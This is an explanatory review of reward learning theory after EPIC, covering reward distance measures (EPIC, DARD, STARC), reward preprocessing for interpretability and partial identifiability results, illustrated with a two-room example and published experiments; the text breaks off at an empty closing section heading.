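# Adam Gleave and reward learning theory after EPIC: DARD, STARC and partial identifiability

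## Comparing reward functions with EPIC, 2020 to 2021

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function sets this reward by giving a number to each step the agent takes. For many tasks nobody can write a reward function that captures what people want, so researchers use programs that learn one from human data, and then need a way to tell whether the learned function is any good. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two reward functions without training an agent on either one. Gleave did this work as a doctoral student at UC Berkeley and later founded FAR.AI, a non-profit for AI alignment research.

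Four papers followed EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), by Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute and UC Berkeley, introduced a variant called DARD to try to make such comparisons dependable for learned rewards. Gleave co-wrote the other three. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), with Erik Jenner, tried to turn a learned reward into something a person can read. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), with Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and two others, tried to work out how much any amount of data can reveal about a reward. *STARC* (2023), with Skalse, Sumeet Motwani and three others, sought stronger guarantees for the distance between rewards. Gleave's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, connected much of this work through the observation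 that many different reward functions specify the same objective, so it makes sense to study whole classes of equivalent rewards.

### Rewards, policies and the trouble with testing

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a next state s'. The environment's transition dynamics give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. A triple (s, a, s') with probability zero is an impossible transition. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to every triple, including impossible transitions.

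A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Its expected return is the average total reward the agent earns by following it, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and the regret of any other policy is how far its expected return falls below that.

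Reward learning means inferring a reward function R from data, which may be expert demonstrations, people's choices between two stretches of behaviour, or numerical labels on single steps. Before EPIC, researchers usually checked the result by what Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, in which they train a policy on the learned reward and watch how it behaves. Training takes a lot of computation, and Jenner and Gleave add that a poor outcome is hard to interpret, because the reward may be wrong or the training algorithm may have failed to optimise a good one.

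A bad reward can also pass when it is judged by the agent's behavior. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Gleave and colleagues used the line "We learn rewards, not policies" in the slides for their EPIC conference talk to sum up the case for a different kind of test.

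### Two rooms, one objective

The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Conversely, Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

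Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious way to change a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Their method, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step, where Φ is any function that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do all the later pairs. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't affect because it has no influence over where it starts. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from positive rescaling, may change which policies are optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

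Engineers use shaping on purpose to give a learning agent hints. Learned rewards may also include shaping unintentionally, since people who give feedback tend to reward progress towards a goal as well as reaching it.

An environment with two rooms, A and B, is enough to show the effect. The agent has two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", which always work; if it chooses the room it is already in, it stays there. The discount is γ = 0.5. The "arrival" reward is 1 for each step that ends in B and 0 for each step that ends in A. The shaped version of this reward uses the potential Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

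| Step | Arrival reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | +5 | 6 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B to B | 1 | −5 | −4 |

Going to B is still optimal under the shaped reward, even though staying there, which the arrival reward encourages, now earns −4 per step. Starting from B, an agent that stays forever gets a return of −4 − 2 − 1 − …, which is −8. If it leaves for A and comes straight back for good, it gets −9, and if it leaves and never returns, it gets −10. Under the arrival reward, the same three plans earn 2, 1 and 0. Shaping lowers each return by exactly 10, the potential of the starting room, so the ranking stays the same.

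One way to compare the two columns is by their Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, ignoring scale and constant shifts. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 when the correlation is perfect, about 0.71 when there is none, and 1 when the lists run exactly opposite. For the arrival reward and its shaped version, ρ is about 0.51 and the distance is about 0.49, which is large for two rewards that have the same optimal policy in every environment.

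### How EPIC removes the shaping

EPIC keeps the Pearson distance but first rewrites each reward in a standard form, a step called canonicalisation. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Here E is an average over random draws of S, S' and A. S and S' are drawn independently from a fixed distribution over states, and A (here an action, not the room) is drawn from a distribution over actions. The canonical reward is the reward for the step, plus γ times the average reward for leaving the state where the step ends, minus the average reward for leaving the state where it begins, minus γ times the average reward over all draws of S, A and S'. Raising a state's potential changes the reward for steps into and out of it, and the averages for that state change by just enough to compensate. The average canonical reward for leaving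 any state is zero.

Suppose every state and action in the two rooms is equally likely. Under the arrival reward, the average for leaving either room is 0.5, so the formula subtracts 0.5 from each reward and gives −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 for the four steps in the table. Under the shaped reward, the average for leaving A is 3, the average for leaving B is −7, and the overall average is −2. The step from A to B becomes 6 + 0.5 × (−7) − 3 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, and the step from B to A becomes −10 + 0.5 × 3 + 7 + 1 = −0.5. These values match those for the arrival reward, as do the values for the other two steps. Both rewards therefore have the same canonical form, and their EPIC distance is 0.

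The final comparison also requires a coverage distribution, which sets how much weight each transition gets in the correlation. With that distribution fixed, EPIC is a pseudometric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, like an ordinary distance, but two different rewards can be at distance zero, as equivalent rewards should be. If the true reward is hard to query, researchers can once build a close approximation that is easier to query, then compare every learned reward with it. The triangle inequality gives these comparisons a known margin of error.

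### The button reward

A third reward for the two rooms, the button reward, is 1 whenever the agent chooses "go to B", wherever it ends up, and 0 whenever it chooses "go to A". Because the actions always work, the agent arrives in B exactly when it chooses "go to B", so the button reward equals the arrival reward on every possible transition. Every policy in this environment therefore earns the same under both rewards.

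The two differ only where an action fails:

| Action chosen | Room reached | Arrival reward | Button reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to A | A | 0 | 0 |
| go to B | B | 1 | 1 |
| go to A | B | 1 | 0 |
| go to B | A | 0 | 1 |

Each row can start from either room, which makes eight triples, four of them impossible. Canonicalisation again just subtracts 0.5 from both rewards. With all eight triples equally likely, the rewards agree on only half of them, so the correlation is zero and the EPIC distance is about 0.71.

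Gleave and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a distance that would still be meaningful if the agent moved to an environment with different dynamics, where formerly impossible transitions may become possible. Suppose somebody rewires the building so that "go to B" leads to A and "go to A" leads to B. An agent trained on the button reward still chooses "go to B", lands in A every time, and collects an arrival return of 0 when 2 was available. The shaped reward doesn't have this problem, since shaping is harmless under any dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues grant that one could justifiably count two rewards as different when they differ only on transitions the environment never produces, but their paper is about the problems this causes when the rewards are learned and their values on such transitions are unreliable.

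The distance of 0.71 depends on a coverage distribution in which state, action and next state are independent, the convention Skalse and colleagues use to define EPIC in *STARC*. The original definition leaves the choice of distribution open, and in their gridworld example Gleave and colleagues covered only transitions that can happen. With that coverage, the distance between the arrival and button rewards would be 0. EPIC's robustness to new dynamics therefore depends partly on the user including the transitions that a new environment might allow.

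Even with the narrower coverage, EPIC can distinguish rewards that the rollout method would confuse. In the gridworld, a reward for following a particular path and a reward that penalises falling off a cliff have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. But their EPIC distance is 0.27, and their optimal policies differ on slippery ground, where the agent may slide sideways.

### What the distance guarantees, and how it did in tests

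The main theorem in the EPIC paper bounds regret. If a policy is optimal for reward B but is scored by reward A, the return it loses compared with the best policy for A is at most a constant times the EPIC distance between A and B. The constant grows with the size of A and with the discount factor. It also grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to steps that the two optimal policies take, and there is no guarantee if any such step has zero weight. With uniform coverage of a finite environment, the bound holds for any dynamics.

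The bound can be very loose. For the arrival and button rewards it is above 100, although no policy can lose more than 2. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does. It covers only optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues later proved further shortcomings. Gleave and colleagues also noted that a large distance does not imply a large regret. If both actions sent the agent to a random room, for example, every policy would earn the same arrival return, so the regret would be zero.

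Gleave and his colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point must get round a wall to a goal. They learned four rewards by different methods, measured the EPIC distance from each to the true reward, and trained new policies on them, both in the original maze and in a second one with the wall moved. Measured over a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance was 0.03 for the reward learned from numerical labels and 0.06 for the one learned from comparisons. For two rewards learned from demonstrations, it was 0.40 and 0.89. In the second maze, policies trained on the two close rewards scored about −6 and −5, in line with the −7 of a policy trained on the true reward, while those trained on the two distant rewards scored −23 and −29. Four learned rewards in one task is a small sample, but the gap is wide, and distance and regret also rose and fell together during reward learning.

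The rewards learned from demonstrations also gave an actual example of a problem the rollout method can miss. The algorithm that learned them trains a policy alongside the reward, and in the original maze those policies scored well, at about −5. New policies trained on the finished rewards in the same maze scored −27 and −31.

Coverage also mattered in the maze. The researchers built a misleading reward, identical to the true one except that it was higher near a false goal on the far side of the maze. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 with coverage from random behaviour alone, because random movement rarely gets that far, but 0.40 with the mixture. EPIC was also faster than training policies. For 25 comparisons on a simple control task, a quick version took 17 seconds and a high-precision version almost two hours, while training the policies took more than four hours.

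All of these tests measured rewards against a true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggested that without one, researchers could still group rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in the larger groups. Two years later, Jenner and Gleave wrote more bluntly that without a true reward, EPIC cannot show whether any of the learned rewards is correct.

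## Checking a learned reward function: DARD and preprocessing, 2022

A learned reward function is reliable only on the kinds of steps in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. This is impossible, so the data contain nothing like it, and the reward that the learned function assigns to such a step is arbitrary. EPIC uses many of these arbitrary rewards because it averages over randomly drawn next states, and in a large environment most of the resulting steps are impossible.

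Limiting the coverage distribution to real transitions, as Gleave and colleagues did in their gridworld, doesn't solve the problem. Coverage only affects the final correlation, which is computed after canonicalisation has mixed the arbitrary numbers into the reward for every step.

### How DARD transforms a reward

Wulfe and colleagues kept EPIC's two stages but changed where the next states come from. DARD, short for Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, takes them from a transition model, which can be a simulator or a neural network trained to predict where an action leads. The transformed reward is

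C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

Here A is a random action, S' is a state the agent could reach in one step from s, and S'' is a state it could reach in one step from s'. The four terms are:

- R(s, a, s'), the reward for the step itself
- γR(s', A, S''), the discounted reward for leaving the state where the step ends
- R(s, A, S'), the reward for leaving the state where the step begins
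- γR(S', A, S''), the discounted reward for going from a neighbour of s to a neighbour of s'

DARD needs the γR(S', A, S'') term to finish removing the shaping. When a potential Φ shapes R, the potentials of s and s' cancel among the other three terms, which leaves γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S'). Subtracting the fourth term removes exactly this remainder.

It is also the only term that can still include transitions that are impossible under the real dynamics. The model samples S'' as a successor of s', so the agent may be unable to reach it from S' in one step. Suppose a robot moves along a line of numbered cells, one cell at a time. For a step from cell 5 to cell 6, S' could be cell 4 and S'' could be cell 7, and DARD would then use the reward for a jump of three cells. EPIC would use rewards for jumps along the whole line, so the transitions DARD uses are much closer to those in the data, though some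 still fall outside it.

DARD gives up EPIC's robustness to new dynamics, so it is only suitable if the dynamics in deployment will be very similar to those in the transition model.

### Tests with moving balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, which roughly simulates driving in traffic, an agent heads for a goal while avoiding other balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They compared six rewards, including the true one, and trained an agent on each to see how much true reward it would earn. They ran the whole procedure, including data collection, five times and averaged the results. The table gives the distances from the true reward when the coverage comes from random actions.

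| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on impossible steps too | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
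| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards are neural networks trained to reproduce the shaped reward, and comparing them shows why EPIC can misjudge a reward. In Bouncing Balls, the network trained only on real steps had an EPIC distance of 0.690 from the true reward, about the same as an unrelated reward would have. For the other network, the researchers combined states with randomly chosen actions and next states, so its training data included the impossible steps EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance was 0.014. Agents trained on the two rewards earned almost the same.

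The size of this effect is partly due to the test's design. Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the networks in Bouncing Balls inputs that take abnormal values on impossible steps, such as the squared distance between positions before and after the step. The networks in Reacher had no such inputs, and the regression reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.182.

EPIC failed in a more practical way on Reacher, where it ranked the two ordinary learned rewards in the wrong order. It put the reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than the regression reward, at 0.165 against 0.182, although the agent trained on the preference reward earned 32.8 and the agent trained on the regression reward earned 82.3. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward. EPIC's standard errors were 0.004 and 0.011, so its wrong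 order could be partly due to chance, while DARD's gap is several times its standard errors. Still, it would be hard to tell from DARD's gap of 0.014 that one agent would earn less than half as much as the other.

For these results the researchers used a simple physics model for the balls and the simulator itself for the arm. They then repeated the comparisons with neural networks trained to predict the next state, and most of the distances barely changed. The exception was Reacher with coverage from an expert agent. An expert keeps the arm near the target, where a tiny error in the predicted position can change whether a step earns the bonus for reaching it. There the learned model lowered the DARD distance of the regression reward from 0.184 to 0.143, which made the reward look better than it was. Wulfe and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse in driving, where crashes are so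 rare that a learned model might never predict one. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat crashes could then look the same unless the comparison data include some crashes.

They also report a limitation of DARD. In the maze from the EPIC paper, a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward, but an EPIC distance of only 0.015. The maze has short time steps and a smooth reward, so all the steps available from one place earn nearly the same amount. DARD subtracts these nearly equal amounts from one another, leaving mostly the noise in the learned reward. When the researchers made each time step five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They had already lengthened the steps in Reacher and added the bonus at the target for the same reason, so Reacher suited DARD better than it would have unmodified.

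### Impossible steps that remain

In an appendix to *STARC* (2023), Skalse and colleagues criticised DARD. Wulfe and colleagues had proved no regret bound, so a small DARD distance comes with no proven limit on how much return an agent might lose. The transformed reward is also hard to interpret. EPIC's canonical form is always a shaped version of the original reward, so it ranks policies the same way. DARD's transformed reward need not be a shaped version, because the average of R(S', A, S'') depends on s and s' together, while a shaping term is always the sum of a term in s' and a term in s. Nobody has shown that DARD's transformed reward ranks policies as the original does, or that two rewards with the same transformed version must be equivalent.

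Skalse and colleagues add a counterexample showing that impossible steps can still affect the DARD distance. Three states form a loop, and every action moves the agent to the next state. Two reward functions are zero on every possible step, but on impossible steps one rewards the first action and the other rewards the second. Both functions rank policies in the same order, yet the DARD distance between them is above zero.

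The arrival and button rewards are a similar pair. DARD's transformation subtracts 0.5 from both, as EPIC's did, so the distance again depends on the coverage. The distance is 0.71 when s and s' are drawn independently, as Skalse and colleagues assume in their definition of DARD, and 0 when the triples come from rollouts (recordings of an agent acting in the environment), which Wulfe and colleagues used. The counterexample with the loop also relies on independent draws. With rollouts, both rewards would be zero on every recorded step, so their correlation would be undefined.

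The objection still partly applies in larger environments. In the two rooms, the step from S' to S'' is always possible because each action leads to the same room wherever the agent starts, but on the line of cells that step is often impossible. Two rewards that agree on every possible move but differ on jumps of three cells could therefore have a nonzero DARD distance, even when all the triples come from rollouts.

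Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured how much this matters when the data cover few of the conceivable transitions. They compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped copy of it, for which the correct distance is 0. DARD generally came closer to 0 than EPIC did, and their own method, which adds further terms to the transformation, came closer still. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, EPIC did barely better than comparing the rewards without canonicalisation.

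In the second experiment, a program had to tell which agent a reward belonged to by finding the most similar rewards. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, it was more accurate with DARD than with EPIC in 12 and less accurate in 16. Staying close to the real dynamics evidently helps to remove shaping from sparse data, but DARD isn't better than EPIC for every purpose.

### Looking inside a learned reward

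DARD, like EPIC, is useful only if there is a reward worth comparing with. Wulfe and colleagues suggest fitting one to a small set of hand-labelled steps or, for a system already in use, taking the previous version of its reward as the standard. If neither is available, one can still examine the learned reward itself.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined learned rewards with existing general-purpose tools for neural networks. One of these is the saliency map, which shows how strongly a network's output depends on each part of its input. They applied it to a learned reward for a gridworld in which an agent must reach a goal block. The reward function takes an image from before each step and an image from after it. The correct reward is 1 if the agent in the second image covers the goal's position in the first, but the learned reward depended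 almost entirely on the second image.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the learned reward was 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent that stands on the goal hides it. They tested this with handmade images. When they deleted the goal, the reward was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they drew two goals and put the agent on one of them, the reward was close to 0. They found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores.

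These discoveries were a poor guide to what an agent would do. Agents trained on the faulty gridworld reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even on a grid with two goals. The fault would matter only in an environment with something like an object that deletes all the goals, which the agent would then head for. A saliency map shows every change in a reward's output, including those that don't affect the best policy. Michaud and colleagues concluded that researchers need tools that account for the structure of reward functions.

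### Finding a simpler equivalent reward

Preprocessing, the method that Jenner and Gleave proposed in March 2022, is one such tool. It needs no true reward. Before anyone looks at a learned reward R, the method replaces it with an equivalent shaped version,

R_Φ(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

and searches for the potential Φ that makes R_Φ easiest to read.

Jenner and Gleave tried two measures of how hard a reward is to read:

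- Sparsity cost: E[f(R_Φ(s, a, s'))]
- Smoothness cost: E[f(R_Φ(s₀, a₀, s₁) − R_Φ(s₁, a₁, s₂))], where the two steps follow one another

In both, f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|), and E is an average over a chosen set of steps. A low sparsity cost means most steps earn little or nothing, so the reader can concentrate on the few that earn more. A low smoothness cost means the reward changes little from one step to the next, so the reader can follow its trend. The search uses gradient descent to adjust the potential, which is a table of numbers in a small environment and usually a small neural network in a larger one. The method only needs to query R, so it works on any kind of learned reward.

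The two rooms are small enough to solve by hand. Starting from the shaped reward, the sparsity cost is lowest for a potential of about 1.33 in A and −9.33 in B:

| Step | Shaped reward | After preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −0.67 |
| A to B | 6 | 0 |
| B to A | −10 | 0 |
| B to B | −4 | 0.67 |

The average size of the reward drops from 5 to 0.33, and the reward now clearly shows that the agent should be in B. The result differs from the arrival reward, which has an average size of 0.5, but ranks all policies the same way. The search finds the equivalent reward that minimizes its objective, which may not be the one a designer would have written.

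A different cost function can give a different answer, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several versions. A follow-up paper, *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), gives a rule that picks exactly one reward from each set of rewards that differ only by shaping. The paper develops a version of vector calculus for states and transitions in which a shaping term is the gradient of its potential. The rule picks the reward with zero divergence (in physics, divergence is the net flow out of a point). This gives another standard form for measuring distances between rewards, though it isn't designed to make them readable.

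### What preprocessing recovered

Jenner and Gleave first tested preprocessing on rewards they had shaped themselves. On a 10×10 grid, one reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They added shaping to both, some of it random, and preprocessing recovered something close to the originals. In mountain car, a standard control task, preprocessing recovered the true reward, up to a constant, from two shaped versions and greatly simplified a third, more complicated one.

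Learned rewards were much less clean after preprocessing. On the grid, rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy. Those learned from demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy against each other, were even further from the true reward. In mountain car, preprocessing made the rewards learned from preferences clearly simpler, but some noise remained.

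Jenner and Gleave interpret this noise as real error in the learned rewards. Their search had removed the shaping from rewards equivalent to the true one, so it should also have removed the noise if the learned rewards were just shaped versions of the true reward. This is sensible, but it assumes that the search removes shaping produced by a learning algorithm as well as it removes shaping added by hand. The evidence is also informal, consisting of plots that readers judge by eye, with no numerical score for readability and no test of whether people find more faults in a reward after preprocessing.

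A clean plot can also be misleading, because shaping affects how easily an agent learns. An agent trained on the original reward may get stuck where the simplified version suggests it would succeed.

Some of the remaining noise might be harmless if the agent only ever faces one set of dynamics. Jenner and Gleave point out that the search could then use a wider range of changes, such as S'-redistribution, which alters the rewards for different next states but keeps the expected reward for each state and action. The arrival and button rewards differ in just this way, so the search could turn one into the other. This would be harmless in the two rooms as they stand, but after the rewiring that swaps the two actions, a person who had read the simplified reward would wrongly predict what the agent would do.

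## What data can and cannot reveal about a reward function, 2022 to 2023

More data will correct some errors in a learned reward but not others. The noise that Jenner and Gleave saw after preprocessing might fade with more training data. But no number of demonstrations would show whether a reward contains shaping, because the shaped and unshaped versions lead to the same behaviour. A reward is partially identifiable from a source of data if even unlimited data from that source would only narrow it down to a set of possible reward functions.

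Part of this was already known in economics. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the result that behaviour determines a reward only up to shaping goes back to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues went further in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which they posted in March 2022 and presented at a machine learning conference in 2023. They allowed rewards to depend on the next state, covered comparisons as well as demonstrations, and gave a test for whether the remaining ambiguity matters.

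### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues model a data source as a function f. It takes the true reward R and returns everything that unlimited data from that source would show. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can separate R₁ from R₂, and a learning algorithm that fits the data perfectly could return either. A second function, g, stands for what somebody wants to compute from the learned reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

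f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The same condition can compare two data sources, f and g. If it holds, f is no more ambiguous than g, and anyone with data from f could in principle work out what g would show. Anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f.

This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of sources have no ranking. Suppose every episode in the two rooms starts in A. Shaping lowers the total return of each episode by the potential of A, which is 0, so the return is the same under the arrival reward and its shaped version. Episode returns therefore can't reveal this shaping, but a Q-function can. A Q-function gives the expected return for taking an action in a state and then following a given policy, and shaping lowers that return by the potential of the state.

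But Q-functions have a blind spot that episode returns lack, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution. It covers every change to a reward that preserves

E[R(s, a, S')]

for each state s and action a, where S' is a next state drawn from the transition dynamics. Imagine that "go to B" works only half the time. The arrival reward is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, so the average is 0.5. A reward of 0 for success and 1 for failure has the same average, and the Q-function is the same for both. An impossible transition has no weight in the average, so its reward can change freely.

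Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources that cannot be ranked by ambiguity always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. They also found that most sources leave similar aspects of the reward function undetermined as long as all the data come from one environment.

### What each kind of data leaves open

The main results assume a fixed environment and unlimited data. The last column shows whether each source can distinguish the arrival reward from the shaped version in the two rooms.

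| Data source | What it leaves undetermined | Detects the shaping? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | S'-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrator | S'-redistribution and potential shaping | No |
| Optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | No |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions, the scale of the reward and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Yes |

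An optimal demonstrator reveals the least about how bad the alternatives are. If the best state is always reachable, the demonstrator goes there and never shows which of the others is worst. The demonstrator's behaviour is still enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes each of the actions that tie for best at least some of the time. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour.

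A noisily rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but fewer when they cost more. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the Q-function for acting optimally afterwards. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably it picks the better action. (The result is the same for another common model, maximum causal entropy, in which the demonstrator allows for its own future randomness.)

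In room A, Q* is 2 for "go to B" and 1 for "go to A" under both the arrival reward and the shaped one. With β = 1, the demonstrator therefore goes to B with probability e²/(e² + e), or 0.73, under either reward. In room B, the shaped reward lowers both values by 10, from 2 and 1 to −8 and −9. The difference is still 1, so the probability of going to B is still 0.73. Shaping changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the demonstrator's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between those values.

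Comparisons can distinguish the arrival reward from the shaped reward. A person sees two trajectory fragments, which are short stretches of behaviour, and chooses each with probability proportional to exp(β × its return). Under the arrival reward, the single steps from A to B and from A to A earn 1 and 0, so with β = 1 the person chooses the step to B 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the same steps earn 6 and 0, which raises this to 99.8%.

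This depends on cutting behaviour into fragments. If the person compared only endless runs that all start in A, the shaping would cancel and the comparisons would reveal no more about it than demonstrations do. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. This determines the reward for each step exactly, as the logarithm of the odds of choosing the step over the empty fragment, divided by β, though it is hard to imagine a person comparing one movement of a robot with nothing. If people compare only fragments of equal length, adding the same constant to every reward does not change their choices, but in an endless task the constant does not affect which behaviour is best either.

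### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward function than one who never does, because the error rate also shows how much better one fragment is than the other. A noiseless judge always chooses the fragment with the higher return, so the answers show only which is better.

Suppose an agent can take a sure prize of 2 or an even chance of 3 or 0, and the task ends there. The sure prize is better, since the gamble is worth 1.5 on average. Squaring the prizes gives 0, 4 and 9. A noiseless judge ranks the three outcomes as before, but the gamble is now worth 4.5 on average, more than the sure 4. Noiseless comparisons can't distinguish these two rewards, so they aren't always enough to find the best policy when chance is involved. A noisy judge with β = 1 would choose the top prize over the middle one 73% of the time with the original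 prizes and 99.3% of the time with the squared ones.

A noiseless judge's comparisons can reveal more about the reward function when tasks are longer. In one proof, an agent has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Doing the first action twice earns as much as doing the second once, and a judge who reports this tie rules out every change to the rewards except rescaling.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of noisy data is fragile. The errors must follow the assumed formula exactly, and each pair must appear often enough to measure its error rate. Under the shaped reward, a judge would choose the step from A to A only about once in 400 comparisons, so a small data set could hardly distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 8.

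### Using a reward in a new environment

No data source in the table can distinguish the arrival reward from the button reward, because they differ only on impossible steps. This is harmless until a change like the rewiring makes those steps possible. The best actions under the two rewards are then opposite.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for any true reward and any two sets of transition dynamics, one for training and one for deployment. For each state and action where the dynamics differ, one can choose any number as the expected reward in deployment. Some reward function will match all of those numbers and still fit the training data as well as the true reward does. The result applies to every data source that S'-redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes all the demonstrators in the table.

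For one state and action, the proof treats the reward for each possible next state as an unknown. Matching the training data gives one linear equation, weighted by the old probabilities, and producing the chosen number gives another, weighted by the new ones. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

Even a small change in the dynamics is enough. Suppose "go to B" now fails one time in ten when the agent is in A. A reward could match the arrival reward on every step that was possible before, but be −100 for this failure. Trying to go to B would then give an average of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so an agent trained on this reward would stay in A forever. The example needs an extreme number, and a smaller chance of failure would need a more extreme one. If all rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the average for trying would be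 between 0.9 and 1, and the agent would still go to B. The theorem sets no such limit, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that learned rewards usually fail this badly.

Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments do better here. If both outcomes of an action are possible in training, the comparisons determine the reward for each, and that reward still applies when the probabilities of the outcomes change. The comparisons fail only for transitions that were impossible in training.

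*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended the result to changes in the discount factor. Any change, however small, can make a reward learned from demonstrations as wrong as possible, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes. For example, the shaping terms in the shaped reward cancel only at the discount they were built for, γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.7, each arrival in B leaves a remainder of (0.5 − 0.7) × 10 = −2, which outweighs the arrival reward of 1, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to stay in A.

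The transfer theorem also requires that rewards can vary with the next state. Many researchers use rewards that depend only on the state and action, which eliminates S'-redistribution. But this restriction rules out some reward functions in advance. In the two-room example, it would exclude the arrival reward, since a person who cares about reaching B doesn't care which button gets them there.

Transfer can still fail under the restriction, because it still allows shaping. Suppose the button reward is shaped with a potential of −10 in B and the result is recorded by state and action. In either room, "go to B" now earns 4 less than "go to A", and is worth choosing only because being in B leads to high rewards later. After the rewiring, "go to B" no longer leads to B, so the best policy under the shaped reward always chooses "go to A", which earns nothing under the original button reward.

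One remedy is to collect data in several environments. A demonstrator would change buttons after the rewiring if they followed the arrival reward but not if they followed the button reward, so observing them before and after would show which reward they follow. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that such data can guarantee transfer without identifying the reward completely, provided that the environments' transition matrices (tables of transition probabilities) are linearly independent.

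### Choosing one reward from each class

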